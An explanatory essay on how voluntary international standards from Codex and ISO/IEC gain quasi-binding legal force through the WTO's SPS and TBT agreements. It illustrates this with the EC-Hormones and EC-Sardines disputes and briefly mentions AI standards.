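# How international technical standards acquire binding force, and what that means for AI safety

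## What technical standards are, who writes them, and in what sense they bind

A government bans imports of meat that contains traces of a growth-promoting drug, although an international food standard allows a small residue of it. A country that exports such meat complains to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the government has to defend its ban with scientific evidence.

The standard in that dispute is formally voluntary. It comes from the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), which writes international food standards for two United Nations agencies. According to the commission's *About Codex*, Codex texts are mandatory only where national food law adopts or incorporates them. They carry weight in a trade dispute because a treaty attaches consequences to them. Many standards for machinery and electrical goods gain force in a similar way, through trade agreements, regional law or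 national law, even though the people who wrote them had no power to legislate.

Standards bodies are now also writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of whether AI safety standards could gain force by the same routes. Trade officials already deal with AI rules. The European Union notified its draft AI Act to a WTO committee in 2021, as governments do with product rules that may affect trade (Locks, 2023, *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee*).

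### Standards, regulations and conformity assessment

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, covers most product rules outside food safety. Its Annex 1 defines the basic terms. A technical standard is a document, approved by a recognised body, that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or production methods, and "with which compliance is not mandatory". A technical regulation covers the same kind of subject matter, but compliance is mandatory. Conformity assessment is any procedure for determining whether a product or process meets a standard or regulation, including sampling, testing, inspection, and the accreditation of laboratories that do such work.

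A document on the strength of bicycle frames is a standard as long as manufacturers are free to ignore it. If a government requires every bicycle on sale to meet it, the requirement becomes a technical regulation. In either case, a laboratory that bends frames until they break to see whether they pass is carrying out conformity assessment.

The negotiators took most of their terms from an existing glossary, ISO/IEC Guide 2, in which a standard may be voluntary or mandatory. They narrowed the definition, so in WTO usage a standard is by definition voluntary. They also excluded services, which is relevant to software sold as an online service. Their definition does not require consensus, so a document that a recognised body adopted over objections can still be a standard.

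These definitions cover only whether the law requires compliance. The consequences for a company or government that lawfully declines to comply can range from none to an expensive international dispute.

### How Codex produces a food standard

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up Codex, which first met in 1963. Its members are the governments of 188 countries, plus the European Union as a member organisation. The name means "food code", and the code covers hygiene, additives, contaminants, labelling, and residues of pesticides and veterinary drugs. The central provision for a residue is a maximum residue limit, the highest concentration allowed in a given food.

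A Codex text goes through eight steps. The Commission approves the new work, and the secretariat arranges a proposed draft (steps 1 and 2). Governments and observer organisations comment, and a specialised committee revises the text (3 and 4). The Commission then adopts it as a draft standard (5). After a second round of comments and committee revision (6 and 7), the Commission adopts the final standard (8). The scientific assessment of a health risk is supposed to stay separate from the decision about what to do about it. Members adopted this principle in 1997, and it appears with the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science*.

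Drafts can also be sent back to earlier steps. In April 2005, delegates from 72 member countries met in Paris as the Codex Committee on General Principles and disagreed over draft risk-analysis principles for governments. Mexico, supported by many other delegations, objected to any mention of precaution, arguing that countries could use it to introduce measures with no clear scientific basis. Many others wanted it included. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the Twenty-Second Session of the Codex Committee on General Principles* (2005), the committee returned the draft to steps 2 and 3 for redrafting and further comments.

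Codex tries to decide by consensus. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Information for delegates*, the Commission may vote on a standard only after efforts to reach consensus have failed. In a committee, the chair may invite opposing sides to meet informally and seek agreement. Observers, who include industry associations and consumer groups, can send comments, join working groups and speak after the members, but cannot vote. It is less clear what counts as consensus. In 2005, India was pressing for a definition, and the delegations in Paris disagreed about whether Codex needed one.

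### How ISO and IEC produce an industrial standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write most international industrial and electrical standards. Both are private federations based in Geneva, and their members are national bodies, one per country. Some of these bodies are government agencies and others are private associations.

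Until recently ISO and IEC worked under partly different procedures. The current edition of their Directives, from ISO/IEC (2026), is the first single rulebook for both. For each committee, a national body chooses whether to be a participating member (P-member), with a duty to vote and contribute, or an observing member (O-member), which may comment and attend meetings. It may also stay out altogether. A new standard then normally moves through these stages:

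1. Proposal: the committee holds a ballot, normally of 12 weeks. Work begins if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, commit experts to the project.
2. Preparation: a working group writes a working draft. Experts whom national bodies appoint sit in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries.
3. Committee: national bodies comment on a committee draft for at least eight weeks. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus.
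4. Enquiry: all national bodies, including those outside the committee, may vote on the enquiry draft over 12 weeks.
5. Approval: all national bodies may vote again, over six weeks, on a final draft that nobody can now change on technical points. If the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes, it skips this ballot and goes straight to publication.

In both the enquiry and approval ballots, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Suppose 30 P-members and 10 other national bodies vote. If 20 P-members vote yes, 10 vote no and all the other bodies vote yes, the draft just passes, since 20 of 30 is exactly two-thirds and 10 of 40 is exactly a quarter. If one of the other ten bodies voted no instead, the draft would fail. ISO points out that the second count includes countries that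 had no part in developing the text. Neither count includes abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments.

ISO and IEC define consensus, unlike Codex in 2005. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a draft needs general agreement but not unanimity, and no significant group with a stake in the matter should still oppose it on a point of substance. The committee's leadership judges, case by case, whose opposition is important enough to count. It must try in good faith to resolve that opposition, but it may proceed if the attempt fails, and the objectors can appeal.

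Outside organisations, including manufacturers' associations and industrial consortia, can take part as "liaisons". Some may propose new work and appoint experts to working groups, but they cannot vote in the ballots. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

ISO and IEC hold the copyright in the finished text, and their national members have the right to republish it as a national standard, which is still voluntary. National bodies vote on ISO and IEC standards, whereas governments themselves decide in Codex. Each national body is responsible for taking account of the relevant interests in its own country and need not be part of the state.

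### The Codex acceptance procedure and its abolition

Under an earlier version of the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *General Principles of the Codex Alimentarius*, a country took on obligations under a standard only by notifying the Commission that it accepted the standard. The country could choose how fully to accept it.

Full acceptance of a standard for a particular food required a government to let complying products circulate freely under the name in the standard and to stop non-complying products from using that name. The government also had to ensure that its other food rules did not obstruct sound products that conformed, except on health matters the standard did not cover. It could instead accept the standard with specified deviations and give its reasons. The lightest option was a declaration of "free distribution", in which the country promised to let conforming products circulate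 but not to keep others out. A country could not accept residue limits with deviations, but it could confine its acceptance to imported food. It could withdraw any acceptance by written notice.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Guidelines for the Acceptance Procedure for Codex Standards* made clear that a government that accepted a standard was undertaking to enforce it. The guidelines acknowledged that governments sometimes had trouble reconciling these duties with their own laws, but the Commission had decided not to weaken the duties in any way. That rigidity may be one reason governments stopped using the procedure. Some countries had a looser arrangement, in which a Codex limit for a pesticide residue was the "presumptive" limit, meaning that it applied when there was no other limit.

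By April 2005 many delegations wanted to abolish the procedure. They argued that members had not used it for a long time, that years of talks on revising it had failed, and that the WTO agreements had made it irrelevant. Some delegations and the federation Consumers International preferred to turn it into a simple way to track how countries used Codex standards. This would have been useful because WTO members did not have to notify food safety rules based on international standards, and some Codex members did not belong to the WTO. In July 2005 the Codex Alimentarius Commission abolished the procedure, though Chile and others asked for some monitoring to replace it. Steve Suppan, of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, later wrote about the difficulties facing consumer groups and officials who wanted Codex standards to be more than possible evidence in WTO disputes.

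Abolishing the acceptance procedure probably changed little, because it had long gone unused. The larger change had come in 1995, when the WTO's food safety agreement, the SPS Agreement, took effect and made Codex texts its benchmark. Under the acceptance procedure, a government consented to each standard separately after seeing it, whereas by joining the WTO it consented in advance to a treaty that gives weight to Codex standards, including future ones.

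This also made it riskier to let a standard pass. In 1995 Codex members adopted the principle that, when they agreed on the level of health protection but differed on other considerations, a member could abstain from accepting a standard without necessarily preventing the others from adopting it. But a WTO member could no longer keep a standard out of a dispute by declining to accept it.

### Degrees of force

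"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are too coarse to describe what happened to Codex standards after 1995. The table separates five degrees of force.

| Degree of force | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purely voluntary | Ignoring the standard has no legal or commercial cost | A manufacturer ignores an ISO standard that no customer asks for and no law mentions |
| Commercially necessary | Ignoring it loses business but breaks no law | A supermarket chain buys only from suppliers certified to an ISO food safety standard |
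| Legal presumption for those who comply | Following it counts as meeting a legal duty, unless someone shows otherwise | A country copies a Codex residue limit, and WTO judges presume that its rule is lawful |
| Burden of justification for those who depart | Departing from it is allowed, but calls for reasons and evidence | A country sets a stricter residue limit than Codex and has to produce a risk assessment |
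| Mandatory by law | Ignoring it is illegal | A national food law adopts a Codex limit, and sellers must meet it |

"Quasi-binding" here means that a standard creates a legal presumption or a burden of justification. Ignoring the standard remains lawful in both cases, but the law treats those who follow it better than those who do not. The two often occur together, since the same Codex limit protects a government that copies it and leaves one that sets a stricter limit open to challenge. One can also exist without the other. In EU law, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's request to support a law) gets a presumption in its favour, while a competitor that does not follow it may generally show by other means that its product meets the law.

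The same standard can bind different parties to different degrees. A Codex residue limit may be mandatory for a meat producer in a country that has written it into law, and quasi-binding on the government of a neighboring country that has not. WTO law binds governments, not companies, so a company whose meat exceeds a Codex limit breaks no WTO rule, though it may break national law. Pressure to justify an import limit falls mostly on governments whose limits are stricter than the Codex one, because exporters have little reason to complain about looser limits.

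## How the WTO food safety agreement gave Codex standards legal weight

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, usually called the SPS Agreement, made Codex texts a benchmark. Sanitary measures protect people and animals, and phytosanitary measures protect plants. Each government decides how much risk to accept, but under Article 2.2 it may apply a health measure only as far as necessary, must base it on scientific principles, and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence. Following a Codex standard is the easiest way to satisfy those conditions.

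### Why the treaty names Codex

Annex A(3) of the SPS Agreement defines which international standards the agreement recognises. For food safety they are the Codex standards, guidelines and recommendations on additives, residues of veterinary drugs and pesticides, contaminants, methods of analysis and sampling, and hygienic practice. Two other organisations set the recognised standards for animal health and plant health. Codex texts on the quality or identity of a food, such as the definition of cheddar cheese, are not on the list and come under the TBT Agreement.

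Because the annex includes guidelines and recommendations, a text that Codex issued as advice can become a benchmark in a dispute. Codex texts also have the same status however they were adopted, so the growth hormone standards, which passed in a secret ballot in 1995, count as much as standards that every member supported.

The agreement does not explain why it relies on an existing body, but Article 12.3 suggests a reason. It requires the WTO committee that administers the agreement to stay in close contact with Codex and its two counterparts, to get the best available scientific advice and avoid duplicating effort. The WTO is a trade organisation, and by 1995 Codex had been writing food standards for three decades. Codex also had a trade purpose from the start. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Trade*, its founders expected food to move more freely once countries harmonised their rules.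 Johanson, in *The SPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization*, adds that all three bodies advise developing countries on technical matters, which benefits the WTO. Naming the bodies in the treaty probably had a legal advantage too, since it avoids having to argue in every dispute over whose standards count as international.

One drawback of this choice was that the negotiators attached new consequences to a procedure governments had designed to produce recommendations. Under Article 3.4, WTO members must play a full part in Codex "within the limits of their resources", but the benchmark applies equally to a government that cannot afford to send anyone to Codex meetings.

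### What Articles 3 and 5 require

Article 3.1 requires governments to base their measures on international standards where these exist, unless the agreement provides otherwise. If a national measure conforms to the international standard, Article 3.2 deems it necessary to protect health and presumes that it is consistent with the SPS Agreement and with the GATT, the WTO's general agreement on trade in goods. A complainant can still try to rebut this presumption of consistency, so Codex Alimentarius slightly overstates its effect when it describes national rules that align with its standards as "deemed to meet the requirements" of the WTO agreements.

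Article 3.3 allows a government to adopt a measure stricter than the international standard if there is a scientific justification, or if the measure follows from a level of protection the government has chosen in accordance with Article 5. According to a footnote, there is a scientific justification when the government has examined the available scientific information and determined that the standard cannot achieve its chosen level of protection. In either case, the measure must also comply with the rest of the agreement.

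Article 5.1 is the most demanding of the remaining provisions. It requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment, which for residues in food means evaluating the potential for adverse effects on human or animal health. When the scientific evidence is insufficient for such an evaluation, Article 5.7 allows a government to act provisionally on the pertinent information it has, including information from international organisations and from other countries' measures. The government must also look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

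A government that departs from an international standard has extra work to do even if nobody starts a dispute. Under Annex B, if a planned rule differs substantially from the standard and may significantly affect other members' trade, the government must notify other members and take their comments into account. Article 5.8 lets a country whose exports suffer demand an explanation. Annex C requires a country that keeps out foods because they contain an additive or residue it has not yet approved to consider using the international standard as the basis for access until it decides on approval.

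### The EU's hormone ban and the panel's reading

The text of Article 3.1 did not make clear how strongly it tied governments to Codex. The question came up in a dispute that the case note *European Communities restrictions on imports of beef treated with hormones* identifies as the first under the new agreement.

The WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the appeal report in the case, sets out the history of the ban. In 1981 the EU, called the European Communities in the case, banned the use of hormonal substances on farm animals and the sale of meat from treated animals. It made a temporary exception for five hormones that farmers used to make cattle grow faster, which member states could regulate themselves until the EU had studied their effects. A 1985 directive ended the exception. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive on procedural grounds,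 but EU ministers adopted the same rules again in March 1988.

By then the ban covered three natural hormones (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). It applied to European farmers as well as imports, although member states could let vets use the natural hormones to treat animals and manage breeding.

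The United States and Canada had long allowed hormones for growth promotion, and in 1996 both complained to the WTO. The same three people sat on both panels, the WTO tribunals that first hear a dispute. Codex had standards for five of the six hormones, all but MGA.

In August 1997 the panel ruled against the EU on every point it decided. It treated "based on" in Article 3.1 as equivalent to "conform to" in Article 3.2, so a national measure had to reflect the same level of protection as the Codex standard. It read Article 3.3 as an exception to that duty and held that a government relying on an exception has to prove its case. Once the complainants had shown that a Codex standard existed and that the EU ban was not based on it, the EU therefore had to prove that the ban was justified.

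### How the Appellate Body corrected the panel

The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, rejected most of this reasoning in January 1998. The judges reasoned that a national rule is "based on" a Codex standard if it builds on the standard, but "conforms to" it only if it complies with it. A rule that adopts only some elements of a standard can therefore be based on it without conforming to it. The judges presumed that the negotiators had chosen the different wording deliberately, although Canada had suggested it was accidental.

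The judges' broader objection was that Article 3 sets harmonisation as a goal for the future, whereas the panel's interpretation would have made Codex recommendations binding at once. They were unwilling to assume, without much clearer treaty language, that sovereign states had accepted such a heavy obligation.

On the Appellate Body's reading, a government has a choice when a Codex standard exists:

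- It can adopt the standard completely and enjoy the presumption of consistency.
- It can build on parts of the standard. It then has no presumption in its favour, but it suffers no penalty either.
- It can set its own, higher level of protection. This is a right in itself and not an exception, though the government must comply with Article 5.

The ruling on the burden of proof followed from this. A complainant must always first make a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence and argument to win if the other side fails to answer. Only then must the defending government respond. The judges refused to place a special burden of proof on a government merely because it had departed from an international standard, since that would often amount to a penalty. In practice, a government that sets a stricter limit than Codex still needs a risk assessment that will survive a challenge.

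The EU unsuccessfully argued that its ban had a scientific justification under Article 3.3 and so did not need a risk assessment under Article 5.1. The judges conceded that Article 3.3 was not clearly drafted, but they concluded that a stricter measure needs a risk assessment whichever ground the government relies on.

### Why the EU still lost

The Appellate Body interpreted "risk assessment" broadly. An assessment need not establish any minimum size of risk. A government may rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation, and it need not show that its officials considered the assessment when they adopted the measure. It may also act on the opinion of a respected minority of scientists, a point the European Commission stressed in its reading of the report. But Article 5.1 does require a rational relationship between the measure and the assessment, so that the results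 reasonably support the measure.

The EU's evidence failed even this test. The most relevant studies were a 1982 report by the EU's own scientific committees and assessments by JECFA, the joint FAO/WHO expert committee on food additives. These studies had found the hormones they covered safe for growth promotion as long as farmers followed good veterinary practice. The EU also cited monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general but did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle.

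Dr Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel, estimated that of the about 110,000 women in every million who would get breast cancer, one would get it from eating meat containing oestrogens used as a growth promoter. The Appellate Body noted that, if he was right, up to 371 people in an EU of 371 million might get cancer this way, though that figure is probably too high because it applies a rate for women to the whole population. But Lucier had not studied such residues himself, and the judges did not think his opinion was enough to outweigh studies of them.

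The EU's more promising argument was that if the hormones were safe only under good veterinary practice, farmers who ignored it might create a risk. The panel had excluded this kind of risk on principle, but the Appellate Body overruled it, because a risk assessment should cover dangers "in the real world where people live and work and die". However, the EU had not assessed that danger. Its best evidence was one conference paper that set out a theoretical framework for such an assessment.

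The Appellate Body did not think the EU was using health as a pretext. The panel had found that the EU treated similar risks inconsistently, because it allowed carbadox, a known carcinogen, in piglet feed, and that this concealed a restriction on trade. The Appellate Body rejected the claim of a concealed restriction, citing the depth of public anxiety about hormones in Europe and the fact that European farmers were under the same ban. It therefore reversed the panel's conclusion that the EU had breached Article 5.5, the rule on consistency. So a government can act sincerely, treat its own producers no better than foreign ones, and still lose because it lacks a specific risk assessment. The EU could not rely on the precautionary principle either. The judges found the principle reflected in Article 5.7 but held that it could not override Article 5.1.

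There was no Codex standard for MGA, and the American and Canadian governments refused to submit the studies they knew of, saying they were confidential. The EU still lost on MGA because it had no risk assessment, which Article 5.1 requires whether or not an international standard exists. A Codex standard matters because it gives a government that adopts it a safe harbour from that requirement, and because the scientific work behind the standard is likely to be the best evidence against a government that does not adopt it.

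### Retaliation and settlement

The EU had until 13 May 1999 to comply, but it kept the ban. WTO rules then let the winning side suspend trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the trade it is losing. The parties disagreed widely about that value, so the original panel members returned to arbitrate. The amounts below come from their two decisions, *European Communities* (WTO, 1999) on the American request and a separate WTO decision on the Canadian one.

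| Complainant | Requested per year | Most the EU would concede | Award per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US$202 million | US$53.3 million | US$116.8 million |
| Canada | CDN$75 million | CDN$3.5 million | CDN$11.3 million |

The arbitrators estimated what American exporters would have sold if the EU had lifted the ban on the May deadline. For high-quality beef, they assumed that American exporters would have supplied 92% of an 11,500-tonne import quota at $5,342 a tonne, then subtracted what those exporters could still sell with the ban in place. That left $32.7 million. A similar calculation for edible offal, such as tongue and liver, came to $84.1 million, more than 70% of the total. They excluded a further $20.1 million in sales that the United States attributed to marketing campaigns it would have run, because they found the link to the ban too speculative.

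On 26 July 1999 the WTO authorised both countries to retaliate. According to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, the US Trade Representative's account of the case, the United States put 100% duties on European products with an annual trade value of $116.8 million. It could choose them from a long list that included Roquefort cheese, truffles, mustard, chocolate and small motorcycles. Most of the exporters on that list had nothing to do with hormones. The duties were meant to reduce EU exports by roughly as much as the EU's ban reduced American exports, not to fine the EU or compensate American ranchers.

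In 2003 the EU amended its ban and told the WTO that it now complied. The United States and Canada disagreed, as the European Commission's *WT/DS48* records, and kept their sanctions. The EU then challenged the sanctions in a case that reached the Appellate Body in 2008. *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, a note from the American Society of International Law, reports that the WTO refused to reject either the ban or the sanctions.

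According to the WTO (2008), the EU welcomed the view that panels applying Article 5.7 should not ignore genuine scientific uncertainty, especially where new evidence casts doubt on earlier risk assessments. But it was disappointed that the judges had overturned a finding that the continued sanctions were illegal.

The two governments then reached a commercial settlement. In a memorandum of May 2009, the EU gave the United States a larger duty-free quota for beef produced without the hormones, and the United States kept its extra duties on a shorter list of products. After three years, the quota could grow and the remaining duties could end. The memorandum also suspended the litigation until at least February 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014) found the ban still in force five years later, and the American trade office still lists the case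 as pending. In effect, the EU kept its stricter rule by accepting duties on unrelated exports and later by granting market access for a different kind of beef.

### One residue limit, three countries

Suppose Codex sets a maximum residue limit of 10 parts per billion (ppb) for a drug in beef. Country A adopts the same limit, country B allows no residue, and country C allows 50 ppb. A shipment containing 8 ppb can enter A and C but not B. One containing 30 ppb can enter only C, and one containing 60 ppb cannot enter any of them.

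Only WTO members can bring a case, so the possible complainants are governments, and in practice those whose exporters are losing sales.

| Country and limit | Who has a reason to complain | What the complainant must show first | What the country must then show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 ppb | Governments whose exporters' beef exceeds 10 ppb | That the limit breaches the agreement even though it matches Codex | Very little, unless the complainant overcomes the presumption |
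| B: 0 ppb | Governments whose exporters' beef contains any residue, even within the Codex limit | That no risk assessment reasonably supports a zero limit | A risk assessment specific to these residues in beef, or grounds for a provisional measure |
| C: 50 ppb | Governments whose exporters' beef exceeds 50 ppb | That no risk assessment reasonably supports a limit as strict as 50 ppb | A risk assessment, for which the work behind the Codex limit would probably do |

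Country A has the easiest rule to defend. It has to show that the rule matches the Codex standard and that it holds its own farmers to the same limit. If it adds a testing procedure that Codex does not recommend, it may have to defend the procedure separately.

Country B has the hardest case because it keeps out beef that meets the Codex limit. After the hormones ruling, it can rely on a minority of qualified scientists or use another country's risk assessment, and it can include the risk that farmers will misuse the drug. It does not have to prove that 8 ppb will probably harm anyone. But the assessment has to address residues of this drug in beef, and its results have to support a zero limit, so a study showing that the drug causes cancer in general will not be enough. If the evidence is insufficient for an assessment, B can invoke Article 5.7, provided that it keeps looking for better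 evidence and reviews the ban. It may also have to answer a claim under Article 5.6 that a less restrictive rule would protect its population just as well.

Country C protects its consumers less than Codex recommends, and it is the least likely of the three to face a dispute. An exporter with beef at 8 ppb can sell there freely. An exporter with beef at 60 ppb could persuade its government to complain, but that government would have to argue that a limit five times looser than the Codex one is too strict. C's consumers are most exposed to the residue, but they cannot bring a case. Under the WTO committee's monitoring procedure in Article 12.4, C may be asked to explain why it does not apply the Codex limit to imports, but it faces no penalty for a poor explanation.

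### Whether a voluntary standard can remove discretion

Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate* (2008), argues that Codex standards take discretion away from national regulators even though they are not binding. He starts from the distinction Codex makes between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. The second step is political, and people in different countries may reasonably want different answers, especially when the science is uncertain. When Codex adopts a limit, it chooses one answer by weighing consumers' health against fair trade.

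The SPS Agreement makes it hard for governments to depart from Codex's answer. A government that wants more protection must produce scientific evidence, even if it disagrees with Codex only about how much risk is tolerable. It must also be ready to explain why it treats comparable risks differently, and it may face sanctions if it loses a dispute. Pereira concludes that the Appellate Body has made it "virtually impossible" to set a higher level of protection, and he reports that scholars of Codex tend to regard its standards as binding in practice. If so, citizens who care about a food rule have to raise their concerns while Codex is still drafting it, because their own regulators can no longer respond fully afterwards. Pereira argues that any judgement about Codex's legitimacy has to compare it with how well national regulators perform, and he does not conclude that those regulators should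 simply decide alone.

Pereira also cites an opposing view from the legal scholar Robert Howse, who argued in 2000 that the Appellate Body's approach improves democratic debate about risk. Howse reads the requirement of sufficient evidence as obliging a government to investigate a risk seriously, not to meet a threshold of scientific proof.

"Virtually impossible" seems too strong for the 1998 ruling. The judges accepted minority science and required no minimum level of risk. They also held that unjustified differences in how a government treats similar risks breach Article 5.5 only if they result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The EU lost mainly because it had not produced an adequate risk assessment, which it could have done. Pereira also seems to put too much blame on Codex, since the EU had to produce a risk assessment for the hormone MGA even though Codex had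 no standard for it.

His argument is stronger for a government whose scientists agree with Codex. If an assessment finds a risk of one death per million people, a country can decide that this is too high and ban the substance. But if the assessment finds the substance safe, the country cannot defend a ban under the SPS Agreement, however strongly its voters want one. It can only keep the ban and accept the consequences, as the EU did.

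That option depends on resources. The EU had its own scientific committees and a market so large that the United States accepted better access to it in place of compliance. A small country with few toxicologists would struggle to produce a specific risk assessment and would have less to offer in a settlement. Copying the Codex limit takes such a government almost no work and gives it the presumption of consistency. The loss of discretion that Pereira describes is therefore probably greatest in the countries with the fewest resources to take part in writing the standard.

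## How the WTO agreement on technical barriers reaches industrial standards

Most product regulation outside food safety, from the strength of bicycle frames to the name on a tin of fish, comes under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement). It applies to all industrial and agricultural products, except for health measures under the SPS Agreement and the specifications governments write for their own purchases. It does not cover services, which are getting harder to separate from goods. In *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0*, Lim describes the modern car as a hub of sensors on wheels and warns that mixing goods with services may make it less clear which WTO agreement applies.

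The TBT Agreement pushes governments toward international standards in much the same way as the SPS Agreement, but it names no standards body, so WTO judges have had to decide case by case whose standards count.

### What Article 2 requires

The main duty is in Article 2.4. When a government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, it must use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation. It is exempt if the standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, for instance because of the country's climate or geography or a fundamental technological problem.

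Article 2.5 gives governments an incentive to follow international standards. If a regulation is in accordance with a relevant international standard, WTO judges presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless a complainant shows otherwise. The presumption applies only if the regulation serves an objective named in Article 2.2: national security, preventing deceptive practices, or protecting health, safety, animals, plants or the environment.

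Article 2.2 applies whether or not a standard exists. Under it, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. The article's list of objectives is open, so a government may pursue others, but it cannot claim the presumption for those.

Article 2.9 deals with early warning. If no relevant international standard exists, or a draft regulation differs from it in technical content, and the regulation may significantly affect other members' trade, the government must:

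- publish a notice that it plans to regulate
- notify other members through the WTO secretariat while it can still change the text
- on request, supply the draft and, where possible, point out where it deviates from the standard
- allow reasonable time for written comments and take them into account.

Suppose an ISO standard requires a bicycle frame to survive 100,000 cycles of loading at room temperature. A country that copies the standard to protect riders gets the presumption and doesn't have to notify anyone. A country with very cold winters might add a test at −30°C, arguing that the standard is ineffective for metal that becomes brittle in the cold. It would have to notify other WTO members of the draft if the extra test could significantly affect trade, explain the test to any affected government that asked, and perhaps defend it in a dispute.

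These duties extend beyond technical regulations. Article 5.4 requires governments to base conformity assessment procedures on international guides where they exist, again with exceptions. As Locks points out, a code of good practice annexed to the agreement creates a similar expectation for national standards. An international standard can therefore shape a country's voluntary standards and its testing rules even if its government never regulates the product.

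### How the two agreements differ

| Subject | TBT Agreement | SPS Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Use relevant international standards as a basis for regulations (2.4) | Base measures on international standards (3.1) |
| Grounds for departing | The standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective (2.4) | The country wants more protection than the standard gives and has a risk assessment to support its measure (3.3, 5.1) |
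| Benefit of conforming | Presumption that the regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade (2.5) | Presumption of consistency with the whole SPS Agreement and the GATT (3.2) |
| Limit on restricting trade | No more than necessary for a legitimate objective (2.2) | No more than necessary to protect health, with sufficient scientific evidence (2.2, 5.6) |
| Notice of departures | Required if the effect on trade may be significant (2.9) | Much the same (Annex B) |
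| Whose standards count | No list | Codex and two named counterparts |

Departing from a standard looks easier under the TBT Agreement than under the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures. A government does not need a risk assessment, scientific information is only one of several things to consider, and its reasons need not concern health. But conforming to a standard brings less protection, because the TBT presumption covers only whether a regulation creates an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that copies an ISO standard word for word can still lose a case under Article 2.1 if its regulation treats imports worse than domestic products.

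Officials may deal with the notification duty more often than any other part of the agreement, since it applies even when there is no dispute. According to Locks, governments had notified around 80 cybersecurity measures by June 2023, about 65% of them since 2020.

### The sardines case

In *EC – Sardines*, Peru challenged an EU regulation that allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru exported a different species, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard reserved the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus* but allowed 20 other species to be sold as "X sardines", where X was a country, a geographic area, the species or its common name. The standard allowed a Peruvian exporter to label its tins "Peruvian sardines", but the EU regulation did not. The case fell under the TBT Agreement because the standard concerned the naming of a food, not its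 safety.

The EU raised several objections, and the WTO's Appellate Body rejected nearly all of them in 2002. One objection was that Article 2.4 did not apply to regulations older than the agreement, which dates from 1995. The panel had answered that governments could then avoid international standards by legislating before a standard appeared, and the Appellate Body agreed. On this reasoning, a new international standard can be grounds for challenging an old national law.

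The EU also argued that only a standard adopted by consensus could be relevant, and that nobody had verified that Codex had reached consensus on this one. The Appellate Body pointed out that the ISO/IEC glossary expressly requires consensus while the TBT definition does not, and concluded that the negotiators had left the requirement out on purpose. It added that standards bodies could still require consensus in their own procedures. In any case, the EU had not shown that consensus was lacking, and no vote appears in the record of the Codex session that adopted the standard.

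The Appellate Body next considered what it means to use a standard "as a basis for" a regulation. The EU said it had used the Codex standard because its regulation also reserved the plain name for *Sardina pilchardus*, and it argued that a "rational relationship" between the two texts was enough. The Appellate Body required a "very strong and very close relationship", which it declined to define in general. At a minimum, the regulation could not contradict the standard, and a government could not pick some of the relevant parts and ignore others. The EU had adopted the part of the naming rule that protected the European fish but contradicted the part that let in its competitors. The EU replied that its regulation did not concern other species at all, which the judges compared to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.

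This seems stricter than the hormones ruling, where the same tribunal accepted that a health measure could be "based on" a standard while adopting only some of its elements. The judges left open whether the two phrases mean the same thing.

### Who had to prove what

The EU won one point on appeal, about the burden of proof. The panel had required the EU to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate, reasoning that a complainant could hardly know another government's objectives. The Appellate Body relied on its hormones ruling to reverse this. Peru had to prove both that the EU had not used the standard as a basis for its regulation and that the standard was effective and appropriate for the EU's purposes. If Peru needed information, it could demand an explanation under Article 2.5, write to the enquiry point that every member must maintain, or use the dispute procedure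 itself. Peru doubted that governments would answer such requests fully, but the Appellate Body said it had to assume that they would act in good faith.

*International Food Standards and WTO Law* (Maidana-Eletti, 2014) usefully divides Article 2.4 into three steps: whether a relevant international standard exists, whether the government used it as a basis, and whether the standard is effective and appropriate. But it places the burden of proof on the defending government, which was the panel's view and not the Appellate Body's.

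The reversal did not help the EU, because the panel had also found that Peru's evidence was sufficient. Both sides accepted that the EU was pursuing legitimate objectives: market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition. A standard is effective if it can achieve such objectives and appropriate if it is a suitable way to do so. In this case, effectiveness and appropriateness both depended on whether European shoppers understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*, because then the name "Peruvian sardines" might mislead them.

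The panel was not persuaded that they did. Its evidence included dictionaries, one of them published in cooperation with the European Commission, the regulations of several EU countries, and a letter from a British consumers' association. The EU later submitted letters from other consumer groups, but the panel refused to consider them because they arrived after it had issued its draft report.

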